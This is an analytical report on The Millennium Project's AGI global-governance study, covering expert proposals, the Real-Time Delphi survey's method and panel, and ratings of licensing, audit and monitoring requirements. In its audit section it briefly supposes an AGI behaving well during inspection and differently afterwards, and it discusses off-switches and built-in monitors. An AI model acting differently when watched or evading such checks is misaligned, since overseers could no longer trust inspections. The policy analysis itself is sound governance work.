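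American policy in 2026 has favoured the sceptics. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Altman again suggested an organisation similar to the IAEA at a February summit in New Delhi. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concludes from the same summit that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even as it opposes formal global institutions. Such an institution is the final step of the staged plan, which begins with the United States.

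### Enforcement

The seven answers to question 15, on enforcement powers, range from audits to war.

| Respondent | Powers |
|---|---|
| Irakli Beridze | A trusted method of verification, written into the convention |
| Yudong Yang | Audit standards, with inspections, fines and sanctions |
| Juan Del Ser | Monitoring, audit certification valid worldwide, and accountability for an AGI's owner |
| Anonymous, China Institute of Contemporary International Relations | International criminal law and Interpol, with support from governments |
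| Karl Schroeder | A chip in all AI hardware that adds fixed goals to those of the AI |
| Anonymous, formerly of the OECD | Any power necessary, including invasion and the removal of a country's leaders |
| Ben Goertzel | Control is impossible without "hardcore fascism" |

The last two respondents largely agreed about how much force full control would take, but disagreed about whether it was justified. The former OECD expert regarded a global surveillance dictatorship as arguably better than extinction, but wanted to prevent both. Under question 13, on the centralisation of power, the expert proposed limiting a global authority to the risk of extinction and leaving all other AI policy to countries. Under question 12, on experiments that could inform a treaty, the expert wanted to test every draft against scenarios in which one person or group seized control of the new institution. These safeguards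 make the proposal less alarming, but an authority strong enough to invade a country would still be hard to restrain.

In its August press release, The Millennium Project listed among its "key findings" that enforcement might need extraordinary powers, "potentially including military capabilities". Only one or two anonymous answers support this, which is thin for a key finding. The clearest is from the former OECD expert, who proposed military capabilities under question 7 and invasion under question 15. The member of the Chinese technology association also mentioned force, citing the Second World War as a precedent, but only after serious misuse.

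The Chinese respondent argued more broadly that governments should let companies develop AI first and intervene if something went badly wrong, which would keep the rules flexible. Yang had replied to this idea under question 3, arguing that governments have often regulated a technology only after a disaster, but that after an AGI disaster the AGI might already be in control. Yang and the member of the technology association both worked in China, so the report contains no single Chinese position.

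### Objections to regulation itself

Kelley opposed regulation of any kind. Kelley thought that few things mattered more than achieving AGI as soon as possible, and that researchers should set their own standards. When asked how international agreements could prevent an arms race, Kelley answered, by not existing. The obvious response is Elon Musk's point about companies cutting corners, which Musk supported under question 3 by citing the agencies that regulate medicines and aircraft. Kelley gave no reason to think that AI companies would behave well without supervision.

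Domingos made the narrower complaint that well-meant rules do more harm than good when politicians don't understand the technology, and gave the European Union's data protection law as an example. Russell's answer to question 11 addresses this by giving an agency with technical expertise the power to make detailed rules. Domingos did not oppose all oversight, and expected governments to use their own AI systems to supervise those of companies. Russell replied in the Senate testimony to people who thought AI impossible to regulate, saying that governments had managed to regulate nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. In each case, the provider has to show that the product is safe before selling it.

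Goertzel argued that large companies would influence regulations and use them to shut out smaller competitors, and that intelligence agencies would ignore them. Goertzel thought ownership mattered more than regulation because governments and corporations put their own dominance first, and wanted decentralised networks that anyone could help to build, like the internet or Linux. Voluntary agreements between companies and laboratories could adapt faster than treaties, though Goertzel expected companies to break those too. Goertzel still thought some international agreements were better than none, especially agreements against using AI to kill or spy on people, and suggested a worldwide online vote to advise the UN.

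Several respondents feared that powerful companies would capture regulation. Erwu Liu of Tongji University in Shanghai warned of this, but also said that too little regulation could make existing problems worse. Under question 13, Yang proposed countering capture by making decentralisation part of the rules, through enforcing competition law and promoting open data and open-source software.

Open networks carry a risk of misuse. The former OECD expert worried that terrorists and doomsday cults would find it easier to build a superintelligence as the technology spread. Goertzel argued that criminals use the internet too, but good people outnumber them. That comparison fails if one system could do irreversible damage, because many useful applications could not then make up for a few harmful ones. Goertzel and the OECD expert had no chance to answer each other on that question.

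### Opposite readings of the same answers

A month after Glenn called for a UN convention and agency, Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023), in *Presentation of the Report Phase 1 by the Millennium Project*, gave their Finnish audience a very different reading of the experts' answers. According to one slide, the "message from many of the respondents" was that AGI development itself should not be regulated, and that who controlled and used AGI mattered more. Someone in the discussion found this alarming. But in the same presentation, the futures researcher Osmo Kuusi proposed a UN agency co-chaired by the United States and China, citing the experts' statements in support.

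Counting the answers would not settle which reading is right. In the report, Marcus, Russell, Yang and Hogenhout propose or consider a body like the IAEA. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Bengio had asked for one elsewhere by the time the report came out, and including them would double the count from four to eight without any change in what the experts believed. Respondents also chose which questions to answer, so a missing answer could mean opposition, indifference or nothing.

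Phase 1 is therefore useful as a collection of arguments but doesn't show how much support each one had. The Project left rating the proposals to the survey.

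## How the Real-Time Delphi ran and who answered it

In Phase 2, a much larger group could rate proposals from the 55 experts and the organisers. The survey ran online for nearly seven weeks, and anyone with an email address and a short access code could take part.

### From the invitation to the last visit

The invitation, The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), told readers that someone had recommended them for their experience. It asked for AGI specialists, international lawyers with some UN experience, ethicists, social scientists, futurists and politicians, especially politicians who would be writing their countries' AI rules. Nodes and other contacts of the Project did most of the recruiting. The Project also posted the invitation, with its access code, on its public website and addressed it to everyone studying or working on the subject, so anyone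 who found the page could join. The Project did not publish how many people it invited, so no response rate can be calculated.

Participants entered an email address and the code BNW1, then answered a few demographic questions. The questionnaire came in four sets. According to the invitation, the first two were more technical and suited people with experience of AI, while the other two dealt more with international institutions. Participants could skip any question they were not comfortable answering. They gave each proposed requirement a number up to 10, chose one of five grades for each model of global governance, and could explain their answers in writing.

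The Project promised to list respondents by name unless they objected, but not to attach names to answers unless participants signed them. The only signed comment in print is by Boris Grozdanoff of Sofia, who predicted a 90% chance of a singularity within six years. The staff shortened his comment.

Participants could return as often as they liked until 31 December to read others' comments and edit their own. Some clearly read the other comments. One participant warned that a superintelligence might emerge by stealth. The next commenter began with "Right" and argued that this was why somebody should watch for early signs. Another, who doubted that anyone could audit an AGI's training material, agreed with "others" that impartial regulators would be hard to find. Such exchanges are rare in the printed comments.

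The invitation also defined AGI more loosely than the study did. It described an AI that can create new strategies for new problems as well as humans or better, but left out the ability to edit its own code and act autonomously. The questionnaire may have included the fuller definition. If it did not, some participants rated continuous audits without knowing the organisers' main reason for them, which was that an AGI would keep rewriting itself.

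### A Delphi without rounds

Theodore Gordon, a veteran of the Delphi method, and Adam Pease, who ran a software company, proposed this kind of survey in *RT Delphi* in 2006. They wanted to avoid the long waits between the rounds of a conventional Delphi. In their version, a participant opens a question and sees the group's average or median so far, the number of answers and the reasons people have given. The participant then enters a number. If it is far from the group's, the software flags the difference and invites the participant to explain it. Participants can change their answers at any time until the deadline, and the final result uses the answers in place then. Their worked example, which came from the Millennium Project, was about prioritizing ways to deal with terrorism by a single deranged individual.

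It is unclear how much of this design the AGI survey used. In its general description of the method, the Millennium Project says that both numerical and written results update as answers arrive, but the invitation and the survey report mention only other people's comments. Participants probably saw the running ratings too, since that is the Project's usual practice.

In a conventional Delphi, everyone answers the first round before seeing anyone else's opinion, so the organisers can compare these independent judgements with the final ones. A Real-Time Delphi is faster, but only the earliest participants answer without being influenced by others, unless the software hides the results until a person has answered. Someone who joined the AGI survey in late December may have seen six weeks of other people's views before giving a first rating.

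Evidence on whether dropping the rounds changes the outcome is limited. In *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, Gordon (2007), who invented the real-time method, reported on an early Millennium Project survey about energy and judged its information comparable to what the slower method produces. Tobias Gnatzy and colleagues compared a real-time survey with a conventional one more formally in 2011 and found no great difference in the final results. They too had designed the tool they were testing, but their finding is still the best reason to think that dropping the rounds did not spoil the AGI survey.

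An experiment outside Delphi research, published in 2013, gives more cause for concern. On a news website where readers vote on each other's comments, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments one artificial vote in favour as soon as they appeared. Those comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. An artificial vote against had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it. If the same thing happened in the AGI survey, requirements that appealed to the first raters would have finished with inflated scores, though experts weighing a proposal may be harder to sway than people scrolling through the news.

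The Project could check this by comparing early raters with late ones, or first ratings with final ones, but it has published neither comparison. It also has not published how many people returned or how many changed a rating. These numbers matter because revision is part of what makes a survey a Delphi. Steiner's *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* lists repeated assessment and anonymity among the method's key characteristics. If hardly anyone came back, the survey was an ordinary online poll in which people could read each other's comments.

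### From Phase 1 to 12 questions

The first six questions were lists of requirements. Question 1 was about design concepts for a UN agency that would certify national licensing of AGI, question 2 about what the certification should include, and question 3 about rules for a governance system in general. Questions 4, 5 and 6 added items to these three lists. The first five lists had seven requirements each and the sixth had six, for a total of 41. The sixth also had an entry called "Others", presumably for participants' own ideas. The survey report gives a share of 31% for this entry, but it is unclear what those people were rating.

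Questions 7 to 11 each described a model of global governance, and participants rated its effectiveness as very high, high, 50/50, low or very low. The "50/50" rating is ambiguous because it could mean moderately effective or an even chance of working at all. In question 12, participants described a model they thought would work.

Comparing the questionnaire with the earlier documents shows where many of the requirements came from.

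| Requirement in the survey | Source | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from the verification mechanisms of three weapons treaties | Irakli Beridze, Phase 1, question 8 | The survey dropped Beridze's warning about them |
| Certify national licensing procedures with continuous audits that keep AI in line with "societal values and priorities" | Yudong Yang, Phase 1, question 8 | Yang had mentioned audits and oversight bodies, but not licences or continuous audits |
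| "Rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" | Ben Goertzel, Phase 1, question 3 | The survey left out the decentralised control that Goertzel wanted with it |
| Built-in audit software that pauses and finds out why the AGI "failed or caused harm" | ChatGPT, Phase 1, question 19 | The survey specified that the software should be inside the AGI |
| Ability to distinguish "how we act vs. how we should act" | Glenn's paper for the European Commission | Nothing |

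The first row shows how much could be lost between the Phase 1 report and the survey. In the report, Beridze's advice came with a warning about the treaties' drawbacks, but the survey included only the advice. At least in the published wording, it also referred to the treaties by their initials, "NPT, CWC, and BWC". This requirement received the lowest share of high ratings in the survey, 28%. Raters may have thought the treaties a poor guide, as Beridze partly did, or those from outside arms control may not have recognised the initials.

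A second idea from ChatGPT's answer, criteria for when an AGI may act alone and when it should check with a human, became a requirement in question 5 of the questionnaire. Participants could not have known that two of the proposals they rated closely followed a chatbot's wording.

Glenn had more influence than any of the 55 experts. At least eight of the 41 requirements closely match items in Glenn's Commission paper, which lists possible starting conditions for AGI. They include a log that works like a flight recorder, a ban on subliminal manipulation, human supervision of self-replication, and a rule that an AGI cannot disable its own off-switch. Glenn offered the list to stimulate discussion and hoped that others would define the conditions precisely enough for an auditor to test, but the survey mostly kept the original, looser wording. Participants were therefore rating a mixture of the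 experts' ideas and those of Glenn, the study leader, and the published wording did not show which were which.

### Problems with the wording

Four of the six lists presupposed a UN agency. Someone who wanted national licences without UN certification had no item that expressed this view, and could only give low ratings, skip the list or write a comment. Participants also used the comments to express two other views that they could not rate. One argued that a UN body should be "declarative" and have no enforcement powers. Another thought trade blocs and military alliances would have far more influence over research than either the UN or single countries.

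Many requirements also combined several proposals, so a person who liked one but not another had to give them a single number. One requirement covered security, firewalls, infrastructure and the vetting of staff. Another covered self-improvement and self-replication, both under human supervision, and a participant suggested separating them because self-improvement is an important part of AGI.

The survey report doesn't explain what a score of 10 meant. The questions asked what "should" be included, which suggests desirability, but participants interpreted the scale differently. One liked the idea of UN software inside every AGI but gave it a 7 because it didn't seem realistic. Someone gave two sound ideas an 8 because they doubted the UN could carry them out. Someone gave monitoring for early signs of superintelligence a 10, mostly because a high score would make discussion of it more likely.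 The first two examples partly reflect feasibility, and the third is partly tactical. Murray Turoff's policy Delphi would normally have avoided this by asking about desirability and feasibility separately.

The models in the survey did not include a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, although the Phase 1 experts had discussed that institution most and it still appeared in the Project's slides for Dubai that November. The closest option was a UN AGI agency that would leave some tasks to the UN's telecommunications and development agencies and the World Trade Organization, and its description did not mention inspectors. The ratings therefore can't settle the experts' disagreement about the nuclear comparison.

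Question 11 asked about AGI that emerges from many developers and belongs to nobody. Its wording slightly favored this model by comparing such an AGI to the internet, which "no one owns", and it gave SingularityNET as an example. One participant objected that the internet does have owners and called the simplification dangerous. The other four questions did not compare their models to a familiar success.

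### The top-two share

For each requirement, the Millennium Project published only the percentage of raters who gave it a 9 or a 10. This measure has some merit because people tend to give a 7 or an 8 to anything that sounds sensible, so counting only the highest ratings separates strong support from polite agreement. It is also easier to explain to a politician than a median.

Every rating of 8 or below counts the same, which is a problem. In the following invented example, ten raters use a scale from 1 to 10.

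| Requirement | Ratings | Top-two share | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7 | 50% | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| B | 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 50% | 5.7 | 6 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0% | 8 | 8 |

A and B both have a top-two share of 50%, although nobody objects to A and half the group strongly opposes B. Everyone likes C, but its share is zero. A government looking for rules that most countries would accept should prefer C to B, even though B has the higher top-two share.

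The participant who called two ideas sound and gave them an 8 counted towards neither one's share, just like a participant who thought them worthless. Across the survey, top-two shares range from 28% to 75%. The 70% for human and automatic off-switches is the highest in the first list, but three requirements in the other lists have higher shares. Twenty-two of the 41 requirements have a share of 50% or more. For the other 19, readers cannot tell whether the majority was mildly in favour or firmly against.

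The Project had the information to show this. It published how many people chose each grade for each of the five models, so readers can see, for example, that 23 people thought the chip plan's effectiveness would be very low. But it published no median, measure of spread or number of raters for the requirements.

### How many people answered

According to the survey report, 338 people signed in, 229 gave at least one answer and 113 gave none. The last two figures add up to 342, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong, though a difference of four people is trivial. The Project found it understandable that a third of those who signed in did not answer, since they only wanted to see the proposals, and it counted their reading as an educational benefit.

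Later descriptions make the panel look bigger than it was. The Millennium Project's web page about the study, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, says that 335 people assessed 40 regulations and five models. The organization's *Future AI* (2026) also gives 335 people, but with the original 41 requirements. That figure is close to the 338 who signed in, so it must include more than 100 people who rated nothing. The number who answered anything was about a third lower.

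The 65 countries also belong to the larger group. The survey report names 214 participants, with addresses in 47 countries. Even if the 15 or so unnamed respondents each came from a different country not on that list, the total would be only 62.

Each of the five models had between 179 and 190 raters. The only evidence of how many people rated the requirements is the report's total of 2,109 answers, "both textual and numeric". The models account for 920 of these, which leaves 1,189 for the six lists of requirements and the open question, or about 170 for each. That is close to the numbers for the models, so the Project probably counted a participant's ratings of a whole list as one answer. The open question probably had fewer replies than the lists, in which case the lists averaged somewhat more than 170 each.

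If the Project instead counted every rating separately, 1,189 answers would allow at most 29 raters per requirement, too few for the shares to mean much. This is unlikely, because in four of the six lists two requirements are a single percentage point apart, such as 57% and 56% in the first. If the same people rated everything in a list, a gap that small requires more than 50 raters. Some people may have skipped items, so this is not proof, but a figure of around 180 fits all the evidence.

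With 180 raters, one percentage point is about two people, so the order of requirements whose shares are only a few points apart means little, even before considering who the raters were.

### Who answered

Of the participants who indicated their gender, 76% were men and 24% women. Readers can compare the report's table of regions with the addresses in the list of names.

| Region | Share in the report | Named participants |
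|---|---|---|
| Europe | 38.6% | 83 (39%) |
| North America | 21.6% | 41 (19%) |
| Latin America | 18.6% | 46 (21%) |
| Asia | 17.3% | 36 (17%) |
| Africa | 3.0% | 4 (2%) |
| Other | 1.0% | 4 (2%) |

The published percentages best fit a group of about 306 people, not 229, so they probably describe everyone who signed in and gave a region, including many who never answered. This matters little, because the named participants have nearly the same regional distribution. People from one region were about as likely to answer as people from another.

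The survey represented Latin America clearly better than Phase 1, which had nobody with a stated affiliation there or in Africa. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's population but four named participants, in Egypt, Libya, Kenya and Cameroon. Asia has well over half of the world's population and a sixth of the named participants. Two are from India and none are from Japan.

The distribution within regions reflects where the Project has active Nodes, and a few energetic recruiters can have a large effect on a panel of this size. Bulgaria, with fewer than seven million people, has 12 names on the list, compared with five for Germany and two for France. The chair of the Bulgarian Node, Mariana Todorova, was on the study team. Italy has 18 names and Spain has 14, including five from the LKS group of companies. Sirkka Heinonen and Pättikangas had presented the Phase 1 report at the Finland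 Futures Research Centre in September, and four people from the centre, including Heinonen, are on the list. These four came to the survey better prepared than most.

The participant list has some of the people the organisers had hoped for, including a former Chilean energy minister, an official from the Honduran security ministry, somebody from the UN's staff college and someone from Iceland's parliament (the entry gives only the institution). Stuart Russell took part, as did researchers at Peking University's Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Spanish centre Tecnalia. The list also has a planetarium in Pamplona and two science fiction authors.

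Futurists are much better represented than lawyers. About 20 participants worked for organisations with "future", "foresight" or a similar word in their names, while only two described themselves as international lawyers. The later web page says diplomats took part, but nobody on the list gives a foreign ministry or embassy as an employer. Microsoft is the only large AI company on the list. About 30 people gave no employer, including ten of the 11 South Koreans, so there may be a few more lawyers, diplomats or developers than the list shows.

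Glenn, Gordon, José Cordeiro and Zhouying Jin, four of the nine members of the study team, are listed as participants in the survey. Four more participants gave the Millennium Project or its Mexican branch as their affiliation. Russell, Dan Faggella, Gabriel Mukobi and Karl Schroeder had been among the 55 experts of Phase 1, and so, apparently, had Yudong Yang, whose name appears in a different order.

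This overlap is too small to explain the main results. If all eight people with direct ties to the Project rated a requirement 10, they would add about four percentage points to its share among 180 raters. That could move it past requirements with similar shares, but could not turn a weak result into a strong one. Still, it is odd that people who wrote the questionnaire also answered it, and the Project could easily have left their ratings out.

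### The argument for a broad panel

The organisers recruited a broader panel than in Phase 1 because, they argued, a trusted system of global governance would need politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as AGI experts. This is reasonable, since an engineer may know whether software can monitor an AGI from inside but has no special knowledge of whether a parliament would ratify a treaty requiring it. A broad panel is also more likely to notice omissions, and several of the best comments concern problems that are not technical, such as bribery of the people who operate an AGI.

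But breadth does not make up for self-selection. People who expect AGI soon and believe in international rules had much more reason to spend an hour on a long questionnaire about a UN agency than people who think AGI is decades away or that the UN should have nothing to do with it. Some of these skeptics took part anyway and recorded their reasons for disagreeing. Their share of the ratings is probably smaller than their share of all people with relevant expertise, which would raise the measured support for most of the requirements.

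The invitation suggested that people with AI experience take the technical questions, but this seems to have had little effect. If each list had at least 170 or so raters and each model about 180, then most of the 229 respondents answered nearly everything, and many people without a technical background must have rated the technical requirements too. Their views on an off-switch or an audit are a useful sign of what the public might trust, but weak evidence that either would work.

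The Project published only combined figures, in which a futurist's rating of 10 for a technical safeguard counts as much as Russell's. Separate results for each profession would have made the broad panel much more useful. Lawyers and AI researchers might have disagreed sharply about continuous audits, for instance, and a government would want to know that before requiring them by law.

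## Ratings of licensing, certification and audit requirements

Twenty-three of the survey's 41 requirements concern institutions. Together they describe an approval process in which a developer proves in an initial audit that its system is safe, a national authority licenses the system, a UN agency certifies the country's licensing procedure, and checks continue for as long as the AGI runs. Participants rated the parts of this process separately, in four lists, and the Millennium Project never presented them as a single proposal.

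The wording of the requirements leaves the UN's role unclear. Under most of them, the UN agency would certify a country's licensing procedure, but the one on proof of safety refers to "UN certification of a national license", which could mean that the agency approves every licence. Reviewing procedures would take a fairly small staff, whereas to approve licences the agency would have to check every national regulator's work on every AGI. The survey report's summary contains both versions, but its list of recommendations for the UN refers to certifying procedures, so the Project probably meant procedures.

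### One developer's path through the chain

A hypothetical Brazilian company that has built an AGI to run hospitals would start with an initial audit, in which it must prove that the AGI is safe and follows international principles such as those of UNESCO and the OECD. It must also show how it prevents deepfakes and disinformation, vet its staff, secure its computers, and let auditors search its training material for bias. Several participants expected the process to fail at this stage, because nobody had defined safety precisely enough to prove it and no auditor could get through that much data.

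Brazil's licensing authority issues a licence if the audit goes well. One participant saw no way to enforce any licensing, and another thought none of the rules would work as long as people could own computers privately. A competitor might build its AGI in secret and never apply for a licence, and according to one comment, compulsory registration would encourage this.

The UN agency then examines Brazil's procedure. The survey doesn't specify what happens if the agency finds it too lax, such as whether other countries could keep Brazilian AGIs out. One participant doubted that a UN agency could enforce anything in a sovereign country and recommended persuasion instead.

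Once hospitals use the AGI, software inside it reports continuously to the authorities, and the hospitals keep a log that lets investigators reconstruct the AGI's decisions. Inspectors may arrive unannounced, and UN staff may inspect the code at random. If the company repeatedly commits serious offences, the agency can intercept its chips and electricity. Participants objected that these checks would threaten privacy and trade secrets, that impartial auditors would be hard to find, and that the UN had no power to intercept anything.

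Some participants, asked to describe a model that would work, pointed to existing licensing systems. One favoured aviation, where each country has its own licences, inspections and penalties, and the UN coordinates them. Aviation is the closest match to the proposed chain, since the UN's aviation agency audits how well countries supervise flying and leaves the approval of aircraft to them. Another participant thought only the pharmaceutical model "works". A drug company has to test its product and report the results before selling it, and regulators keep monitoring the drug and can revoke the licence. A third liked the standards body ISO, because investors and company boards would want its mark of approval.

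These comparisons support the early steps in the chain better than the later ones. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, and an airliner does not change its own design, but the organisers expected an AGI to keep rewriting its own code.

### The 23 ratings

The table groups the requirements by their place in the chain and shows each one's top-two share, the percentage of raters who gave it a 9 or 10.

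| Place in the chain | Requirement | Top-two share |
|---|---|---|
| Before a licence | Strict security, safe infrastructure and vetting of staff | 59% |
| | Proof of safety in an initial audit | 57% |
| | Demonstration of how the developer prevents deepfakes and disinformation | 52% |
| | Proof of alignment with agreed international principles | 50% |
| | Audit of training material for bias and shared human values | 49% |
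| Licences and law | Compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI | 57% |
| | Clear distinction between governing AGI and governing ANI | 49% |
| | Clear national liability laws and a defined role for the UN agency | 40% |
| | National licensing procedures ("trust label") | 39% |
| Checks during use | Unscheduled inspections and tests by authorised third parties | 47% |
| | Licensing procedures that include continuous audits | 44% |
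| | Random UN access to code, with protection for trade secrets | 40% |
| | Continual monitoring by an independent body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 38% |
| | Log of use, like a flight recorder | 33% |
| | Real-time audit through built-in software | 29% |
| The UN agency | Ability to address and deter dangerous AGI arms races | 66% |
| | Managers who include AGI experts and ethicists from both public and private sectors | 60% |
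| | Agility to anticipate and adapt to changes in AGI | 56% |
| | Ability to govern both centralised and decentralised AGI | 47% |
| | Protocols for contact between AGIs of different countries and companies | 39% |
| | Power to intercept chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| | UN governance software in every AGI | 33% |
| | Lessons from three weapons treaties | 28% |

Participants rated the five conditions that apply before a licence is granted higher, at 53% on average, than the six checks that apply afterwards, at 38.5%. This result is hard to reconcile with the organisers' view that a single audit would not be enough for an AGI that rewrites itself.

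Raters also scored aims higher than the means of achieving them. Deterring arms races received a 9 or a 10 from 66% of raters, the highest share, but only 38% gave those scores to intercepting chips and electricity, the clearest enforcement power in the same list. The arms-race item also fit poorly in a list about an agency for nonmilitary AGI. One participant saw a contradiction in licensing only civilian systems to prevent an arms race, and another wondered how a civilian agency would control the military. A third suggested a parallel military programme under the UN Security Council. That would involve the right governments, but the United States and China could each veto the Council's decisions.

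National licensing is the central part of the chain, but its share of 39% is 18 points lower than that of a UN convention in the same list, a difference of some 32 people among about 180 raters. The convention may have benefited from not existing yet, since participants could imagine whatever text they liked. The licensing item was also ambiguous, because "trust label" sounds more like a voluntary quality mark than permission to operate. Some people also doubted that governments could enforce licences. The published figures don't show how much each of these reasons contributed to the gap.

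The figures also don't show how many people wanted the whole chain. Proof of safety got high marks from 57% of those who rated it, and licensing from 39%. Because these shares add up to less than 100%, the proportion who gave high marks to both could be anything from zero to 39%, even if the same people rated both. It is probably nearer 39%, since people who favour one strict rule for AGI tend to favour others, but the Project could have calculated it exactly.

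Built-in audit software is the check most specific to AGI, but only 29% gave it a 9 or a 10, the lowest share of any audit. One participant compared it to the governor that stops an engine from running out of control. Participants seem to object less to software inside the machine than to its connection with governments. In a different list, 55% gave a 9 or a 10 to built-in software that pauses an AGI after an unexpected action and starts an evaluation. One participant thought real-time monitoring might be possible in totalitarian countries but would be very difficult in democracies. UN software in every AGI, updated like an anti-virus program, was rated only slightly higher, at 33%. One faulty update to such software could affect every AGI at once.

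Some items may have received low shares because their descriptions were confusing. The IPCC reviews published climate research and does not monitor compliance with rules, so it is a strange model for a body that would check licences every day. The liability item combined national laws with the role of the UN agency, so its 40% is a poor measure of opinion on liability alone. Two commenters considered liability necessary, one of them because so little could be prevented beforehand.

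### Objections and replies

One participant called proof of safety essential but found the word "safety" too vague. They suggested first defining red lines for obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as self-replication or advising terrorists on designing bioweapons, and then requiring formal proof that an AGI complies. This makes the task much smaller, because auditors no longer have to decide what a safe AGI is in general. However, a formal proof needs a mathematical description of the forbidden behaviour. That might be possible for self-replication, but whether advice helps a terrorist depends on what the words mean and who is asking. For that red line, auditors would have to rely on tests, which can find violations but can't prove that there are none.

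Proving alignment is even harder. One participant said people have no way to establish it even among themselves, and another called it difficult to guarantee or quantify. AGI regulators could follow drug regulators, who accept evidence from trials instead of proof and can withdraw a product that turns out to be harmful. AGI regulators would then depend heavily on the later checks, which participants rated lowest.

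Training material would also be hard to audit in practice. One participant pointed out that a dataset may contain trillions of tokens, the words and fragments of words from which a language model learns. One trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion English words, which would take one person about 5,700 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. Software could search the data much faster, but people would still have to specify what to look for. Another participant counted some 150 cognitive biases and doubted that experts would agree on which material was damaging. The first participant wanted inspectors to check the AGI's output instead. This is feasible and wouldn't require companies to hand over their data, but an AGI might behave well during an inspection and differently afterwards.

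Participants also questioned who could audit an AGI impartially. One considered continuous audits a good objective but gave them only an average score for this reason. One proposal in the comments was to choose auditors from countries not directly involved in AI, and another was to use an independent board of evaluators from around the world. Auditors from countries without an AI industry would have less commercial interest in the result, but would probably also have less experience with the systems.

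A more familiar solution is to use professional firms. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by an American group that supports such audits, compares AI auditors to accountants, who risk their reputation when they approve a company's books. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. However, the risk to Arthur Andersen's reputation did not prevent the bad audit.

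Logs of use divided participants more evenly. One called them an open door to privacy violations, and another wondered which organisation would receive all the data. The reply was that plane crashes were much harder to explain before aircraft had flight recorders, and that logs could similarly reveal intrusions and why an AGI went beyond its limits. The comparison also suggests a way to protect privacy, since a flight recorder stays on the aircraft and investigators normally read it after something has gone wrong. If users kept their logs and had to open them only after an incident, no central organisation would need to collect the data. The requirement does not specify who may read a log or when.

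One participant expected some countries to refuse the UN random access to code, and proposed that national agencies read the code and report to the UN instead. This is a good compromise because it divides the work in the same way as the rest of the chain. It would be weakest where a government owns the AGI, since the national agency would then be inspecting its own government's system.

Participants objected more bluntly to giving the UN the power to intercept chips and electricity. One wrote that the UN could not do this without much greater international policing powers than its charter allows. Another predicted a black market. The Project's summary partly answers the first objection by having the UN act in cooperation with governments, which control their own borders and power grids. But this would not work if the offender's government refused to cooperate or was itself the offender.

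One participant preferred rewards to penalties and proposed giving developers who volunteered for monitoring early access to the most advanced chips and research, so that fewer systems would be developed in secret. The participant wanted to start soon, before better algorithms made advanced chips unnecessary. The plan would require the countries that make the chips to be willing to share them.

### Comparison with Schuett and colleagues

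Another expert survey found stronger support for outside audits. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 92 experts 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, and 51 responded. Of the respondents, 98% agreed that companies should commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models, and one person disagreed. In the Millennium Project's survey, 57% gave a 9 or 10 to proof of safety in an initial audit, and 47% gave a 9 or 10 to unscheduled third-party inspections.

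Part of the difference comes from the rating scales. The 98% combines "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree", so it includes mild support that a top-two share leaves out. "Strongly agree" alone, the highest of five options, is a fairer comparison with the top two of about ten. By that measure, support for audits was 84%, still much higher than 57%. People may also choose "strongly agree" more readily than a 9 out of 10.

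The wording probably explains more. Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract statements had raised agreement, because people might have objected to specific procedures. Their statement on audits leaves the choice of auditor to the company and mentions no government, licence or penalty. Two statements about informing a government in advance received much less support. Only 37% strongly agreed that companies should register large training runs with a state body, and 25% that they should notify one before deploying a powerful model. Government involvement did not always lower agreement, since 76% strongly agreed that companies should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and other AGI companies. But licensing also takes place before release, and the Millennium Project's 39% for it does not look unusual beside the 37% and 25%.

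Their results also cast doubt on the idea that experts care less about checks after release. Of the 37 people who rated the proposal, 78% strongly agreed that companies should continually evaluate their deployed models for dangerous capabilities. Companies would do these checks themselves, whereas the Millennium Project's continuous audits, at 44%, would be part of a national licensing procedure that the UN certifies. The Millennium Project's participants may have disliked the role of national licensing and the UN more than the continuous checks.

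The panels were also very different. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and about half worked at AGI companies. The Millennium Project's participants included many futurists and very few people from AI companies. Only Stuart Russell is named in both surveys' lists. Respondents from academia and civil society rated audits almost exactly the same as company employees did, so company employees do not account for the high support. The three groups shared specialist knowledge and probably a prior belief that advanced AI needs outside scrutiny.

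The two groups may also have been thinking of different machines. In *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance real time* (2023), Glenn told Millennium Project participants that an AGI "has agency and acts as if it were conscious". Schuett and colleagues asked mainly about "powerful models", which respondents could picture as successors to the products of the time, and it is much easier to imagine auditing a product than something that seems conscious.

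### The law in late 2026

By late 2026, some American states had laws on audits, but the main state laws on advanced AI did not require a licence. California's law of September 2025 relies mostly on disclosure. Its main provisions include a channel for reporting critical safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers and civil penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) puts New York's law and parts of the EU's AI Act in the same category, since they generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

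Illinois went further in July 2026. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains that large developers must undergo independent audits from 1 January 2028, annually rather than continuously. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk without using the vague word "safety". The definition covers a model's contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. This resembles the red lines a participant suggested, but it limits harm rather than behaviour. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists reports developers must publish before releasing a model but mentions no permission they must obtain.

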